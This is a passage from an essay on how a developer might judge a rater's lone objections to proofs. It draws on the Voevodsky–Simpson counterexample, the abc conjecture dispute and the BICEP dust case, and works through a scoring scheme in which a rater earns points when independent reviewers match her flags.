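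Discussion may also barely change people's judgements. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Over about four months, participants estimated the risk of various catastrophes, first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. They could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. At the end, the median expert still put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

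The participants read many of the same arguments but started with different views about which kinds of evidence to trust, and little happened during those months that could have proved either side wrong. A developer shouldn't infer from persistent disagreement that the question has no answer or that the truth lies in the middle.

### A counterexample that took fifteen years to win

Around 1990 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a paper claiming to prove that a fairly simple kind of ∞-groupoid can describe every homotopy type. Homotopy types describe shapes while ignoring any stretching or bending, and ∞-groupoids record the paths within a shape, the ways of deforming one path into another, and so on without end.

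In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a preprint arguing that Voevodsky and Kapranov's result could not be true. His counterexample was based on the ordinary sphere. Voevodsky wrote in the summer 2014 newsletter of the Institute for Advanced Study that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. He remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013.

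Voevodsky gave two reasons for the delay. First, Simpson had a counterexample but could not show where the published proof went wrong, so nobody could tell whether the mistake was in the proof or in the counterexample. Second, both Kapranov and Voevodsky had strong reputations by 1998. Other mathematicians had enough doubts to stop using the result, but none came forward to challenge its authors.

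The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky now carries a warning that Simpson showed the main theorem to be false. The error is described there as "probably" in the proof of Lemma 3.4, so its location remained slightly uncertain even after everyone agreed that there was a mistake. According to the page, Simon Henry carried the original approach through in a later paper.

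Simpson was qualified and gave a specific reason, but he was alone in objecting, and he was contradicting two experts who knew the subject extremely well. A developer scoring him after one year, or ten, would have recorded an unconfirmed objection that the authors rejected. Counting public objections would have been just as misleading, because many people who had doubts said nothing. Voevodsky's eventual acceptance is much better evidence than an ordinary colleague's would be, because he had more reason than almost anyone to find a fault in the counterexample.

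Voevodsky's reputation led mathematicians to overlook another mistake. From 1993 several groups studied one of his papers in seminars and used it in their work, but none noticed that a key lemma was wrong. He discovered the error himself in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and looks like arguments they already know. A rater who had flagged the lemma in 1993 would have spent years at odds with people who appeared to agree that it was correct, most of whom had not checked it.

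### The abc conjecture

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. According to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern*, the work is about a thousand pages long and uses a new theory that he had spent some 20 years developing alone. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix announced that they had found a gap that could not be repaired. They had travelled to Japan to discuss it with Mochizuki, who replied that they had drawn false conclusions by treating different objects as the same.

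A journal accepted Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture eight years after he first posted it, according to Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published*. Its publication in 2021 did little to settle the matter, partly because Mochizuki was the journal's editor-in-chief. Peter Woit of Columbia University wrote in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that only a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham still defended the proof. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes a deadlock in which most specialists regard the conjecture as open and hardly any are willing to discuss it publicly. Mochizuki devotes much of his *Report on the Current Situation* (Mochizuki, 2025) to what he calls mathematical misunderstandings.

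Unlike Simpson, Scholze and Stix could point to a particular step. Identifying the step evidently isn't enough to produce agreement if the two sides disagree about what the objects in it are. Each side thinks the other has misunderstood, so neither would regard the other's failure to be convinced as evidence against its own view.

The size of the majority is also less informative than it looks. Few mathematicians have worked through the theory, so most of those who reject the proof are relying on Scholze and Stix. As Goldman argued about the guru's followers, people who would have agreed whether or not the guru was right add no evidence. Brian Conrad of Stanford University reported better evidence in December 2017, before Scholze and Stix announced their finding. Several mathematicians had separately told him that they could not follow the proof at the same point, which Scholze and Stix later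 criticised. But this supports only the claim that something at that step is unclear, because competent readers could also get stuck there if the step were correct but badly explained.

Both sides might accept a machine-checked proof if they agreed on its definitions. The ZEN Mathematics Center is running a project to check Mochizuki's theory in Lean, and *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents skeletal code for the disputed step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean's developers announced within a day that they had "full confidence" in the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

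### Testing a rater by her early flags

These cases suggest a way to use convergence without relying on a majority vote. When a rater raises a flag that no one else has raised, the developer immediately records the step she objects to and her reason. Other reviewers later examine the same outputs without knowing that anyone has flagged them. The developer then counts how often they report the same finding.

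Agreement among experts supports a rater's finding only if they identify the same flaw, which takes more than reaching the same verdict. In October 2026 a Korean ninth grader, Jung Gi-hyo, posted an AI-assisted proof that a 62-sided solid cannot pass through a hole in an identical copy. He told the Korea JoongAng Daily that he could not verify every detail, but thought the conclusion unlikely to be wrong because another paper had reached it by a different approach. The other paper supports the conclusion but not the individual steps of Jung's proof, as with Song's preprint and OpenAI's lattice theorem.

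Suppose a later reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing a particular subtle flaw, and a 0.5% chance of making the same mistaken objection to a sound step. If one reviewer independently reports the rater's finding, the odds that she is right rise by a factor of 40 (0.20 ÷ 0.005). The rater who worked beside two weak colleagues was right about 35% of her lone flags, and one independent match would raise the probability that such a flag is right to about 96%.

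If the reviewer instead reads her flag and finds it convincing, the probability rises only to 71%, as in the earlier example, because reviewers are far more likely to accept a mistaken objection that someone has argued for than to come up with the same one on their own. Whether a reviewer is persuaded also depends on the rater's eloquence and reputation, so reviewers would accept more flags from a well-known rater even if the flags were the same.

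New data can make up for some of the lost independence. In March 2014 the BICEP team announced that its telescope at the South Pole had detected ripples in spacetime from the beginning of the universe. Raphael Flauger, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, suspected that the team had underestimated the dust in our galaxy, which can produce a similar signal. The Institute for Advanced Study reports that in September researchers on another project, the Planck satellite, confirmed his point about the dust. His doubts were well known by then, so the test was not blind, but the Planck team had its own measurements.

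Reviewers who are not influenced by the rater's flag can also share her mistake. If they and the rater learned from the same faulty textbook, the chance that one of them makes the same mistaken objection might be 10% instead of 0.5%. A match would then only double the odds that she is right, raising the probability from 35% to about 52%.

A rater can also get many matches by flagging everything. Suppose five independent reviewers, with the same 20% and 0.5% rates, read a batch of proofs containing 1,000 steps, of which 50 are flawed. The table compares three raters, who each earn one point for every flag that at least one reviewer matches and lose a third of a point for every flag that no reviewer matches.

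| Rater | Flags | Flags that are right | Matched | Unmatched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 15 | 10.2 | 9.8 | +6.9 |
| Flags steps at random | 20 | 1 | 1.1 | 18.9 | −5.1 |
| Flags every step | 1,000 | 50 | 57.1 | 942.9 | −257 |

Without a penalty for unmatched flags, a rater who flags every step would easily get the highest score. If each match earns one point and each unmatched flag loses a third of a point, a rater breaks even when a quarter of her flags are matched. The developer should set the penalty in advance, and make it larger if investigating false alarms is expensive. He should also score every rater the same way, because a large number of early flags from one rater is weak evidence of her skill if her colleagues' lone flags are matched as often.

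Even the careful rater has nearly as many unmatched flags as matched ones, although three quarters of her flags are right. All five reviewers will miss a given flaw about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so the developer shouldn't treat an unmatched flag as a proven false alarm. If he can estimate the reviewers' rates from planted flaws, he can correct the count as he would for an imperfect verifier, and on average the corrected count will equal the true number of correct flags, 15.

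The test fails when the flaws are so subtle that reviewers hardly ever find them. If each reviewer had a 2% chance of noticing each of the 15 flaws the careful rater flagged, she could expect about 1.6 matches and a score of −4.6, almost the same as the rater who flags at random. It would take about 55 reviewers to give each flaw the same chance of a match as before. Simpson's objection would probably have done badly on this test too. For flags like these, the developer will usually do better to show a few specialists the rater's reasons and have them check the disputed steps, even though they will then know what she thinks.
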